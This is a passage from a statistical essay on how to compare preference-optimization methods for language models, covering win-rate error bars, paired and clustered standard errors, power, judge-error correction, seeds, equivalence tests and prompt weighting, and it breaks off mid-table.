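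The same calculation works for a raw win rate. DPO's lead of 1.1 points over R-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 amounts to about nine of the 805 prompts, so removing nine prompts on which DPO won and R-DPO lost would erase it. The share of prompts to remove is roughly the size of the lead, however many prompts the test has. A lead of half a point on a million prompts would be far beyond chance, yet removing the right 0.5% of them would still erase it. The check therefore measures the size of a lead, and a standard error is still needed to tell whether the lead is real.

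### Prompts that carry little information

Some prompts can hardly favour either method because all reasonable answers to them are nearly the same. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in training data in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, they sampled pairs of answers from a model and calculated the probability that the first answer in each pair is preferable. They called the variance of these probabilities preference variance, which can be at most 0.25. It is near zero for "Are you an AI assistant?", where the answers barely differ, and high for "How to hack a computer?", where some answers comply and others refuse.

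Guo and colleagues argue that prompts with low variance in the model's preferences contribute little to DPO training, and they derive an upper limit on a prompt's training gradient that shrinks as this variance falls. As stated, the limit cannot hold at the first training step. The trained and reference models are identical at that point, so the variance is zero even though DPO's gradient generally isn't.

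Guo and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. With Llama 3.1 and UltraFeedback, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.9% for a random half. The high-variance half also did better in the other three combinations of model and dataset. In another test, the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4.

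Uninformative prompts make a difference between two methods harder to detect. Suppose that methods A and B give equivalent answers to 250 of 500 prompts, the judge has to pick a winner and chooses A half the time, and A wins 60% of the other 250. A's overall win rate is 55%, which is 2.2 standard errors above one half. On the informative prompts alone, its win rate is 3.2 standard errors above one half.

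Preference variance measures how much one model's answers to a prompt vary. A high-variance prompt may still fail to separate two methods, because both can produce the same mixture of good and bad answers. It also adds noise, so it needs more repeated answers than a prompt on which each model is consistent.

### Subgroups found after the fact

Anyone who searches the results for prompts on which the losing method wins will almost always find some. Suppose method A is truly 2 points better than method B on every kind of prompt, and a test has 50 prompts of each of ten kinds. If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 40 points across prompts, A's measured lead on each kind has a standard error of 5.7 points. On average, B will score higher on three or four of the ten kinds, and A has only about a 1% chance of leading on all ten.

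Looking only for significant results does not solve the problem. If the methods are equal on all ten kinds of prompts, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 40%. The winner's curse will also make that difference look larger than it is.

The best protection is to choose a few kinds of prompt before seeing any scores, then test whether the difference between the methods varies across them (a test for interaction). *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends giving a subgroup result more weight when the subgroup was one of a few chosen in advance and the interaction test is significant.

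A subgroup suggested by the results needs to be tested on new data. An experimenter can search one half of the prompts and test the finding on the other half, or collect new prompts of the same kind. For a claim about training methods, the new test should also use newly trained models, since the pattern may be specific to one training run. Medical researchers face the same problem. Olsen, Stechuchak and Steinhauser (2019), in *Comparing internal and external validation in the discovery of qualitative treatment-subgroup effects*, used an algorithm to search a trial of 135 patients for groups that benefit from opposite treatments, and then studied how to validate what it found.

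When no new data are available, Heller and Solari's method gives limits on how many groups have positive or negative effects. The limits stay valid whichever of the original groups the researcher later chooses to look at, but they don't cover new groups drawn up to fit the results. In the breast cancer example, which has four groups, one version of the method shows with 95% confidence that the first treatment is better in the first group and worse in the fourth.

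## How should a claim that one method beats another be tested?

To test whether one alignment method beats another, an experimenter should score both on the same prompts, train each several times, tune them with equal effort and collect enough data to detect a difference that matters. The experimenter should also name the main comparison in advance, because a paper with nine methods and four benchmarks has 144 pairwise comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance.

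### The error of a single win rate

If every judgement is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate depends only on the true rate $p$ and the number of independent prompts $N$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a win rate of 50%, the errors on the usual judged sets are:

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
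| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 80 (MT-Bench) | 5.6 | ±11.0 |

The last row applies only if the judge picks winners on MT-Bench instead of giving its usual ratings. Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He notes that the standard error formula for right-or-wrong scores tends to overstate the error when scores can also fall between 0 and 1.

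Using 1.96 standard errors as the 95% margin assumes that the average follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this assumption fails on small test sets. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

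The normal interval is least reliable for win rates near 0% and 100%. If a method wins on 2 of 80 prompts, the normal interval runs from −0.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.7% to 8.7%. At 40 wins out of 80, the two intervals are almost the same, with margins of 11.0 points for the normal and 10.7 for the Wilson. The choice of interval therefore matters most for extreme win rates, such as the very low ones that a strict judge or a strong comparison answer can produce.

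### Paired differences

The error of one score is not the error of the difference between two. If $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across prompts, the difference has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Suppose that both methods beat a fixed comparison answer about half the time on 805 prompts:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
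|---|---|---|
| 0 (or pairing ignored) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The experimenter can subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt and compute the standard error of those differences. This gives the same answer as estimating $r$ separately. It requires the scores for individual prompts, which is a good reason to publish them.

Wang's rule that the variance of a difference on one question is about $p(1-p)$ corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers and may not hold for tests scored by a judge. Pairing alone would probably not settle the order of DPO and R-DPO on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's raw lead is 1.1 points and each method's standard error is about 1.1 points, so the lead would be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.87.

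Pairing helps most when each model also answers every prompt several times. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the sampling temperature is not a substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, and two-thirds of it comes from chance in the answers, which averaging can remove. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and half wrong every time. The variance is still 1/4, but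 all of it comes from the questions, so averaging repeated answers can't reduce it.

### Prompts that belong together

The formulas so far treat every prompt as independent. Questions about the same passage, variants of one template and the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation are not. For such groups, or clusters, Miller uses a clustered standard error. With $D_{ic}$ as the difference between the methods on prompt $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar D$ as the average over all $N$ prompts, it is

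$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (D_{ic} - \bar D)\Big)^2}$$

If the prompts in a cluster tend to favour the same method, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error of single models' scores by 1.1 on one reading test, 3.05 on another, and 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages.

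*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a model's score varies more when the same number of problems comes from fewer clusters. In GSM-Symbolic, each cluster is a set of variants of one grade-school math problem, generated from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws, compared with 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were just as wide with 10 templates as with 100, and with 10 they contained the target score only 51% of the time.

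The usual planning formula multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster. With Qiu's estimate of $\rho = 0.74$ and ten variants per template, the factor is 2.8, so 100 prompts are as informative as about 13 independent ones. The factor may be smaller for comparisons of methods, because the correlation comes partly from shared difficulty, which cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's.

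Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with 10 templates, and resampling whole code repositories on SWE-bench Verified gave 53% with two repositories. To correct for this, Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier results that cover more sources and uses it to widen the intervals, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets.

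If a claim is about a fixed mix of domains, the domains don't need a cluster correction, though related prompts within a domain still do. When Qiu fixed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in MATH-500, the ordinary intervals covered the target 99% of the time, compared with only 58% when the mix changed from draw to draw.

### The smallest difference a test can find

A test that finds no significant difference may simply be too small. The minimum detectable effect at the 5% level with 80% power is

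$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE} \approx 2.8\,\text{SE}$$

Spangher and colleagues calculated that their comparisons with the SFT model, on 200 prompts each, had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but they don't say how large an effect. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points and the minimum detectable effect is 9.9 points, so the comparisons can reliably distinguish a method that wins 60% of the time from one that makes no difference.

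This assumes a judge that makes no mistakes. Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If its errors are symmetric, meaning that it misjudges wins and losses equally often, a true win rate $w$ appears as

$$0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$$

A true win rate of 60% then appears as 54%. A test with 200 prompts would detect this difference from 50% only about 20% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,200 prompts. For the observed rate to be 60%, the true rate must be about 75%.

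The symmetric model is probably too pessimistic here. It implies that even a method that won every comparison would score only 70% on average, yet GRPO scored 75% on summarization. The judge may be more accurate on these comparisons than on the ones used to measure its accuracy, or its mistakes may favour the trained models. The second explanation is plausible because both the judge and the reward model used in training are Gemma models.

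The 200 prompts are also a weak basis for ranking the methods against each other, because each method's win rate has its own error. The minimum detectable gap between two methods is 14 points if their results are uncorrelated across prompts, and about 10 points if the correlation is 0.5. Eleven of the eighteen methods score between 56% and 69% on summarization with the larger judge, so most gaps within that group are too small to detect reliably.

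An experimenter can correct a judge's average errors by having people label a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected share is

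$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The same formula works for wins and losses. With $q_0 = q_1 = 0.7$, it turns 54% back into 60%. It does not restore the lost power, because dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the standard error by 2.5, and uncertainty about $q_0$ and $q_1$ increases it further.

The correction can even make a comparison worse if the judge treats the two methods differently. Suppose that A and B both truly win half the time. The judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 70% for A, but 72% and 68% for B because it is biased toward B's style. B then scores 52% and A 50%. Correcting both scores with A's error rates leaves A at 50% but raises B to 55%, and adding prompts will not remove this false lead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one calibration sample for all models needs a justification, and warns that modest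 leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

### Training runs and tuning

Testing a claim about two methods, rather than two trained models, requires several training runs of each method. Each run, rather than each prompt, is then one data point in the test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, recommends at least 10 seeds per configuration, and at least 30 if the effect is small. It also recommends using the same random numbers for the methods so that their runs can be paired.

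The number of runs needed depends on the measure. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning runs, accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change they tested to the data or training recipe, but the reasoning was 100% Greek in all three runs. One run might be enough to show that training changed the language of the reasoning, but not that it improved accuracy.

Equal tuning matters because the winner's curse also applies to the choice of settings. Suppose a team tries 27 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, then picks the setting for its method with the highest win rate on 805 prompts. If all 28 models were equally good and their scoring errors were independent, the chosen model would appear about 3.5 points better than the baseline. The gap would be somewhat smaller if the errors were partly shared. Choosing the settings on separate prompts removes this bias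 from the final score, but a method with 27 attempts still has a better chance of finding settings that suit it.

Spangher and colleagues searched the same number of settings for every method and chose the values after talking to the methods' inventors. This is much fairer than comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. However, the learning rates they report searching (1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5) don't include 5e-7, which several of the best runs used.

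Equal tuning budgets can also leave one method better tuned than another. Three values per hyperparameter, as in this search, may be enough for a method that works over a wide range of values but too few for a more sensitive one. Plotting each method's best score against the number of hyperparameter combinations tried would show whether the ranking depends on the budget.

### Twenty variants of DPO

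Li trained DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5 billion parameters and compared each variant's GSM8K scores with DPO's using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 62% if the tests were independent. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.26%.

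These are the results for DPO and the variants with p-values below 0.1, apart from two that also scored higher than DPO:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| RDPO | 46.8% | 2.5 | −3.0 | 0.084 |
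| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The result is the same under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains, and states that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. That is far too optimistic. With five runs per method, a single test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 2 standard deviations for 80% power. At the corrected threshold it needs about 3.4. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, the minimum detectable effects are:

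| Runs per method | One comparison (points) | 19 comparisons, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

With five runs per method, the chance of detecting a true 1-point difference is about 10% even without the correction. Raising it to 80% would take about 80 runs per method, or 150 with the correction. ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant after the correction, but the test would usually miss an effect of that size. The uncorrected 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with a large improvement.

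The seed fault in Li's code makes these results harder to interpret because it gave supposedly different runs the same data order. The code didn't pass a seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets that order and uses seed 0 by default. Three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%, and repeating such runs adds no further evidence.

It is unclear how far the fault affected the 20-variant test. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs. Identical models should get identical scores, because the models always chose the most likely next token, yet the variants' standard deviations range from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The losses and the scores may come from different sets of runs, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the runs were copies of one another, the p-values would not be evidence about the training methods.

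In Li's reruns with working seeds, three per method, SimPO was again far behind DPO, by 10.4 points, so that result is sound for these settings. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. IPO's lead of 3.2 points (Welch test, p ≈ 0.01) would not be significant after correcting for 19 comparisons, but it is a further sign that some variants may be better than DPO on this task.

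Other experimenters can avoid the problem by checking that runs with different seeds end with different losses before counting them as replicates.

### Showing that two methods are equally good

Showing that two methods perform the same requires an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference is not evidence that they do. The experimenter chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. In the standard version, the methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

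None of Li's variants passes a test of equivalence to DPO with a margin of 1 or 2 points. Hinge, which replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, comes closest to DPO, scoring 0.1 points higher. With five runs each, the 90% interval for that difference runs from about −2.7 to +2.9 points. The data would support equivalence within 3 points, but Li's conclusion that the choice of loss matters by only about 1 point needs a much narrower interval.

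Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Suppose a judge compares A's and B's answers directly and the true win rate is exactly 50%. Showing with 80% power that the rate is within 2 points of 50% takes about 5,400 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which is enough to show with the same power only that the rate is within about 5 points. Most papers on alignment methods therefore lack the data to call two methods equally good and should say that the comparison is inconclusive.

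### What papers report

There appears to be no published count of how many preference-optimization papers report seeds, intervals or tests. Reporting varies widely between papers. Lahlou and colleagues answer a checklist question about error bars in one sentence, which refers to the "standard variance" in a table. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should state what the error bars capture, such as the training seed or the choice of test data, but Lahlou and colleagues do not do so in their answer.

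*SD-Search* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with a search engine, reports average scores over five seeds per method of 0.428 for its own method and 0.404 for a rival, each with a standard deviation of 0.008. The paper calls the gap consistent but doesn't claim significance, because five seeds is a modest sample. A Welch test on the published figures gives a p-value below 0.01, so the evidence is stronger than the paper suggests. Readers can run that test only because the paper reports the standard deviations and the number of seeds.

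*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report an apparent reversal. It compares two systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, using three generation runs per system and paired differences. On a scale from 0 to 2, the paper's own system led in correctness by 0.060 under one form of grading and trailed by 0.010 under another. Both intervals include zero, so the paper treats the change in which system leads as uncertainty and does not claim that the grading reversed the ranking. The system's lead in completeness was 0.226, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.344, which excludes zero.

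The best evidence about overstated gains comes from reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, list the evaluation settings used for 21 published models. The temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of answers per problem from 1 to 64. Three of the models were scored on one answer per problem on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, so a single answer could change the score by 3.3 points.

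Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one protocol, with ten evaluation seeds on the smallest tests. These seeds change the sampled answers, not the training run. The Open-RS models had been reported to gain 10 to 15 points over their starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the retest, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, was the only reinforcement-learning model built on that starting model for which they found robust gains across benchmarks.

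Part of their argument is too strict. They note that the gains fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs, but an average over ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3, which they class as showing no significant improvement, leads the starting model by 6.0 points on AIME 2024, or 2.6 standard errors. That lead would be significant in a single test on those 30 problems, though not after a Bonferroni correction for the nine models compared with this baseline. On AIME 2025 its lead is only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

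The choice of baseline can matter more than the error bars. Oat-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, scores 79.4% on MATH500. That is 15.1 points above the base model's 64.3%, but 3.5 points below the 82.9% scored by Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model. The gain over the base model is real, but it does not show that the new method beats existing ways of training the model.

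Oat-Zero beats the stronger baseline, the instruction-tuned model, by 12.3 points on AIME 2024 but trails it by 1.9 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as overfitting to the older test.

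## Which prompts should be used, and how should they be weighted?

An evaluation should use the kinds of prompts its claim covers, and weight them by how common or important they are to the people who will rely on the result. Experimenters should state the weights and report how much the weights would have to change to reverse the ranking of the methods.

### Every win rate assumes a population of prompts

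Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that any evaluation meeting two conditions is a form of win rate. First, for a single prompt, with one answer from the model and one comparison answer, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Second, scores must combine in proportion to prevalence. If 30% of prompts come from one population and 70% from another, the overall score must be 0.3 times the score on the first plus 0.7 times the score on the second. The same must hold for mixtures of the model's answers and of comparison answers.

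The proof is short. In the simplest case, the first condition makes the score $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability of a win and $h$ is some increasing function. Any finite collection of prompts and answers is a mixture of such cases, so the second condition settles the rest:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim q(y_0 \mid x)} \Big[ h\big( P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

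Here $p(x)$ is the target distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the model and $q$ is the source of the comparison answers. If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. The experimenter has to choose $p$ and $q$ to compute the score, so a win rate is meaningful only for a specified population of prompts.

The choice of $h$ can also change the ranking. Suppose method A has a 55% chance of winning on each prompt, while B has a 95% chance on half the prompts and a 10% chance on the other half. A leads on the ordinary win rate, by 55% to 52.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, B leads by 0.37 to 0.20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ranking methods by average log-odds is the same as ranking them by average reward, so average reward and win rate can give different rankings for the same answers.

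Not everyone has to accept the second condition. A developer who cares most about a model's weakest domain would compare models by their lowest domain score, which is not a weighted average. The theorem also doesn't cover AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, because of its length correction.

### What the usual sets contain

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five older test sets, with these counts from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*:

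| Source | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 23% |
| Koala | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness set | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 10% |

People wrote the Self-Instruct prompts for testing, the Koala prompts are real user queries, and the Vicuna prompts tend to be easy. Each older set's share of AlpacaEval seems to reflect how many prompts it could supply, not how often people make each kind of request. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn in its documentation that the prompts may not represent advanced uses of language models.

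*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* selects Arena-Hard's prompts by difficulty and topic. The paper starts with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removes duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and groups the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checks each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The paper drops prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that average fewer than five. From the more than 500 topics left, it picks 250 at random and takes two prompts from each.

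Arena-Hard gives a topic that thousands of visitors asked about no more weight than a rare one, but it separates models well. Among 20 leading models, 87.4% of pairs have confidence intervals that do not overlap on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. The prompt filter does not depend on which model wins on a prompt, so it does not directly favour any model, but it does favour methods that are good at technical problems.

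*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares the contents of many more tests. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. A small language model assigns each question to one or more of six broad subjects, and its labels matched existing ones 87% of the time. Researchers use Chatbot Arena, MMLU and MixEval to measure general ability. By BenchHub's labels, humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the prompts in Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MMLU and in MixEval, a benchmark meant to resemble real user queries.

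A benchmark's name can be a poor guide to its contents. About 65% of the English questions in BenchHub fall outside the subjects that the benchmark they came from claims to cover. Adapting a benchmark's format to another language can also change its mix of subjects. Science and technical subjects make up 76% of the Korean version of MMLU, while the English original leans toward the humanities and social science.

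### How much realistic mixes change the order

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also reports the scores of 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions. In total, 29.5% of model pairs (31 of 105) are ranked in the opposite order on science questions than on art and sports questions. Labelling errors probably do not explain this, because they make the subjects more alike. Deliberately corrupting 30% of the labels reduced the share of reversals to between 16% and 19%.

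Few people ask only about science or only about art and sports, so a second experiment used more realistic mixes. It drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions under each of four rules: at random from the whole pool, equally from the six subjects, or in the subject proportions of MixEval or Chatbot Arena. The table gives the average accuracy of six of the strongest models:

| Model | Random | Equal subjects | MixEval mix | Chatbot Arena mix |
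|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.3% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67.3% | 64.0% | 65.3% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 66.2% | 62.9% | 66.1% | 65.8% |

The top-ranked model changes only under the Chatbot Arena mix. Across the four rules, 8 of the 105 pairs of models change order at least once, and the two models in each of these pairs score within 2.1 points of each other under random sampling. The bottom five models keep their places under all four rules. In a parallel experiment with Korean questions, the top three models also keep their places.

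The paper emphasizes a larger figure, the 53.3% of its English comparisons in which a model's ranks under two rules differ significantly. With 100 sets per rule, a small but consistent shift in a model's typical rank is enough for significance, so this figure does not mean that half of the rankings reversed. The eight reversals better show what an ordinary change of mix does, since alignment methods are often as close as those eight pairs.

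Weights designed for a particular use can also change the winner, but they have to match that use. In the paper's legal chatbot example, Qwen3-30B beats Qwen3-Next-80B by 70.7% to 69.8% on a score that gives equal weight to law questions, reasoning questions on any subject, and questions that need a free-form answer. On the law questions alone, Qwen3-30B loses by 63.8% to 66.8%. It wins overall because of its strength in general reasoning, and a law firm may not want that to decide which model it uses.

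### Prompts that resemble the training data

A test can also favour a method whose training prompts resemble the test prompts. This is clearest when the training data contains exact copies of test prompts, which let a model learn the answers in advance. Even without copies, training on prompts from one source may help most on new prompts from the same source.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this second effect in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs built from either real user requests in the LMSYS chat logs or synthetic prompts. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers. On held-out LMSYS requests, the model trained on real requests had a higher average reward and a higher win rate. Both measures rose clearly during training, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show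 progress.

Familiar prompts change a ranking only if some methods benefit from them more than others. Sun and colleagues' main comparison offers a hint that this happens. They trained every method on LMSYS prompts and measured win rates against the SFT model on new LMSYS prompts and on AlpacaEval's:

| Method | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
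| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| RPO | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |

RPO is their own method, used here in its offline form with two answers per prompt. It trains the model to match the size of the reward gap between the answers, whereas DPO uses only which answer is better. At both model sizes, SimPO beats RPO on the familiar kind of prompt but trails it on AlpacaEval. This repeated pattern suggests that familiarity affects the ranking, but the 8B gap on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error and the 70B results come from single runs. KTO is last in every column, so its rank does not depend on how familiar the prompts are. The choice of $h$ may also matter, since SimPO has a slightly higher average reward than RPO on AlpacaEval at 8B despite its lower win rate.

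Sun and colleagues' design is a good model for other comparisons. They used one set of 1,024 LMSYS prompts to tune settings and choose checkpoints, a second set of 1,024 to test on familiar prompts, and AlpacaEval to test on unfamiliar ones. Reporting the two test results separately shows whether a method's lead extends beyond the training source. Developers should not use the test prompts until the method is final.

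### Equal weights

Equal weighting is simple and leaves experimenters little room to pick weights that favour their own method. It can mean equal weight for each prompt or for each domain. In the BenchHub experiment, random sampling corresponds to equal weight for each prompt, and equal subjects to equal weight for each domain. Only two of the 105 pairs of models change order between the two.

However, equal weights depend on decisions that have nothing to do with users. If a designer splits technology into coding and engineering, technology counts twice in an average over domains. Similarly, a duplicated question counts twice in an average over prompts. BenchHub's English benchmarks share 285 pairs of nearly identical questions, most of them exact copies. About 100 of these pairs are between GSM8K and a test of tool use. Anyone who combines benchmarks should remove the duplicates first.

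### Weights from usage logs

If the claim is about how methods perform on the prompts people currently send, logs of real conversations are the natural source of weights. But the users of one service may not resemble those of another, and weighting by frequency can give too little weight to rare but important requests, such as a question about a drug overdose. Many logged prompts are also too easy to distinguish between good models.

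The Arena-Hard paper tested the last point with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It compared 250 prompts chosen by its filter with 250 chosen at random. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.92 for the filtered prompts and 0.46 for the random ones. The random prompts still separated 76% of model pairs with confidence, so noise does not fully explain the lower correlation. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may also have different preferences from human voters on easy prompts.

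An experimenter can collect extra prompts of an informative kind and still weight the results by the logs, at the cost of precision. Suppose that hard technical requests make up 10% of the logs but 400 of the 500 test prompts, and that the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 40 points across prompts of either kind. With the weights restored to 10% and 90%, the standard error is

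$$\sqrt{0.1^2 \times \frac{40^2}{400} + 0.9^2 \times \frac{40^2}{100}} \approx 3.6$$

points, compared with 1.8 for 500 prompts drawn in proportion to the logs. The reweighted test is only as precise as a proportional sample of about 123 prompts, because the 100 ordinary prompts have to carry 90% of the weight.

### Weights learned from preferences

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learn the weights from preferences between models. Their method gives each question $m$ a weight $w_m$, so that model $i$, with result $x_{im}$ on that question, scores $s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{im}$. For every pair in which model $i$ is preferable to model $j$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$. Minimizing this loss adjusts the weights so that preferable models tend to score higher.

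One study used 21,065 questions from five benchmarks and results for more than 4,000 models. It learned the weights from models below 30 billion parameters, then used them to rank the larger models by helpfulness. The learned weights ordered 76.5% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 60.5% for equal weights and 67.8% for the single task that best matched the target.

Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the target preferences with reward models that scored answers to IFEval, so the weights may reproduce the reward models' biases. The method also needs about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models can be enough if they are the right ones, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them in advance.

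A comparison of alignment methods never has 1,000 trained models, so its weights would have to be learned from a public leaderboard, where models differ more and in other ways. Learned weights are also hard to interpret because they reflect how well a question predicts preferences, not how often people ask it. The loss also allows negative weights, which would reward wrong answers. Learned weights are more useful for predicting user preferences from cheap tests than for defining which method is better.

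### No single score

An experimenter can avoid choosing weights by reporting each domain or quality separately. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) does this for qualities, rating each answer on several dimensions. An average can hide differences between models on individual subjects. In BenchHub's results, among pairs of models within 5 points of each other overall, the median gap is 1.24 points on the whole set but 4.70 points on a typical subject.

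Separate scores for each domain leave the final choice to the reader, who still needs weights if neither method leads in every domain. They also give authors more results to choose from when they write the abstract. A practical compromise is to report the score for every domain, choose one set of weights in advance for the headline result, and show when other weights would change the winner.

### A worked report

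The BenchHub results for the two strongest models are enough for a report of this kind. These are their accuracies by subject:

| Subject | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
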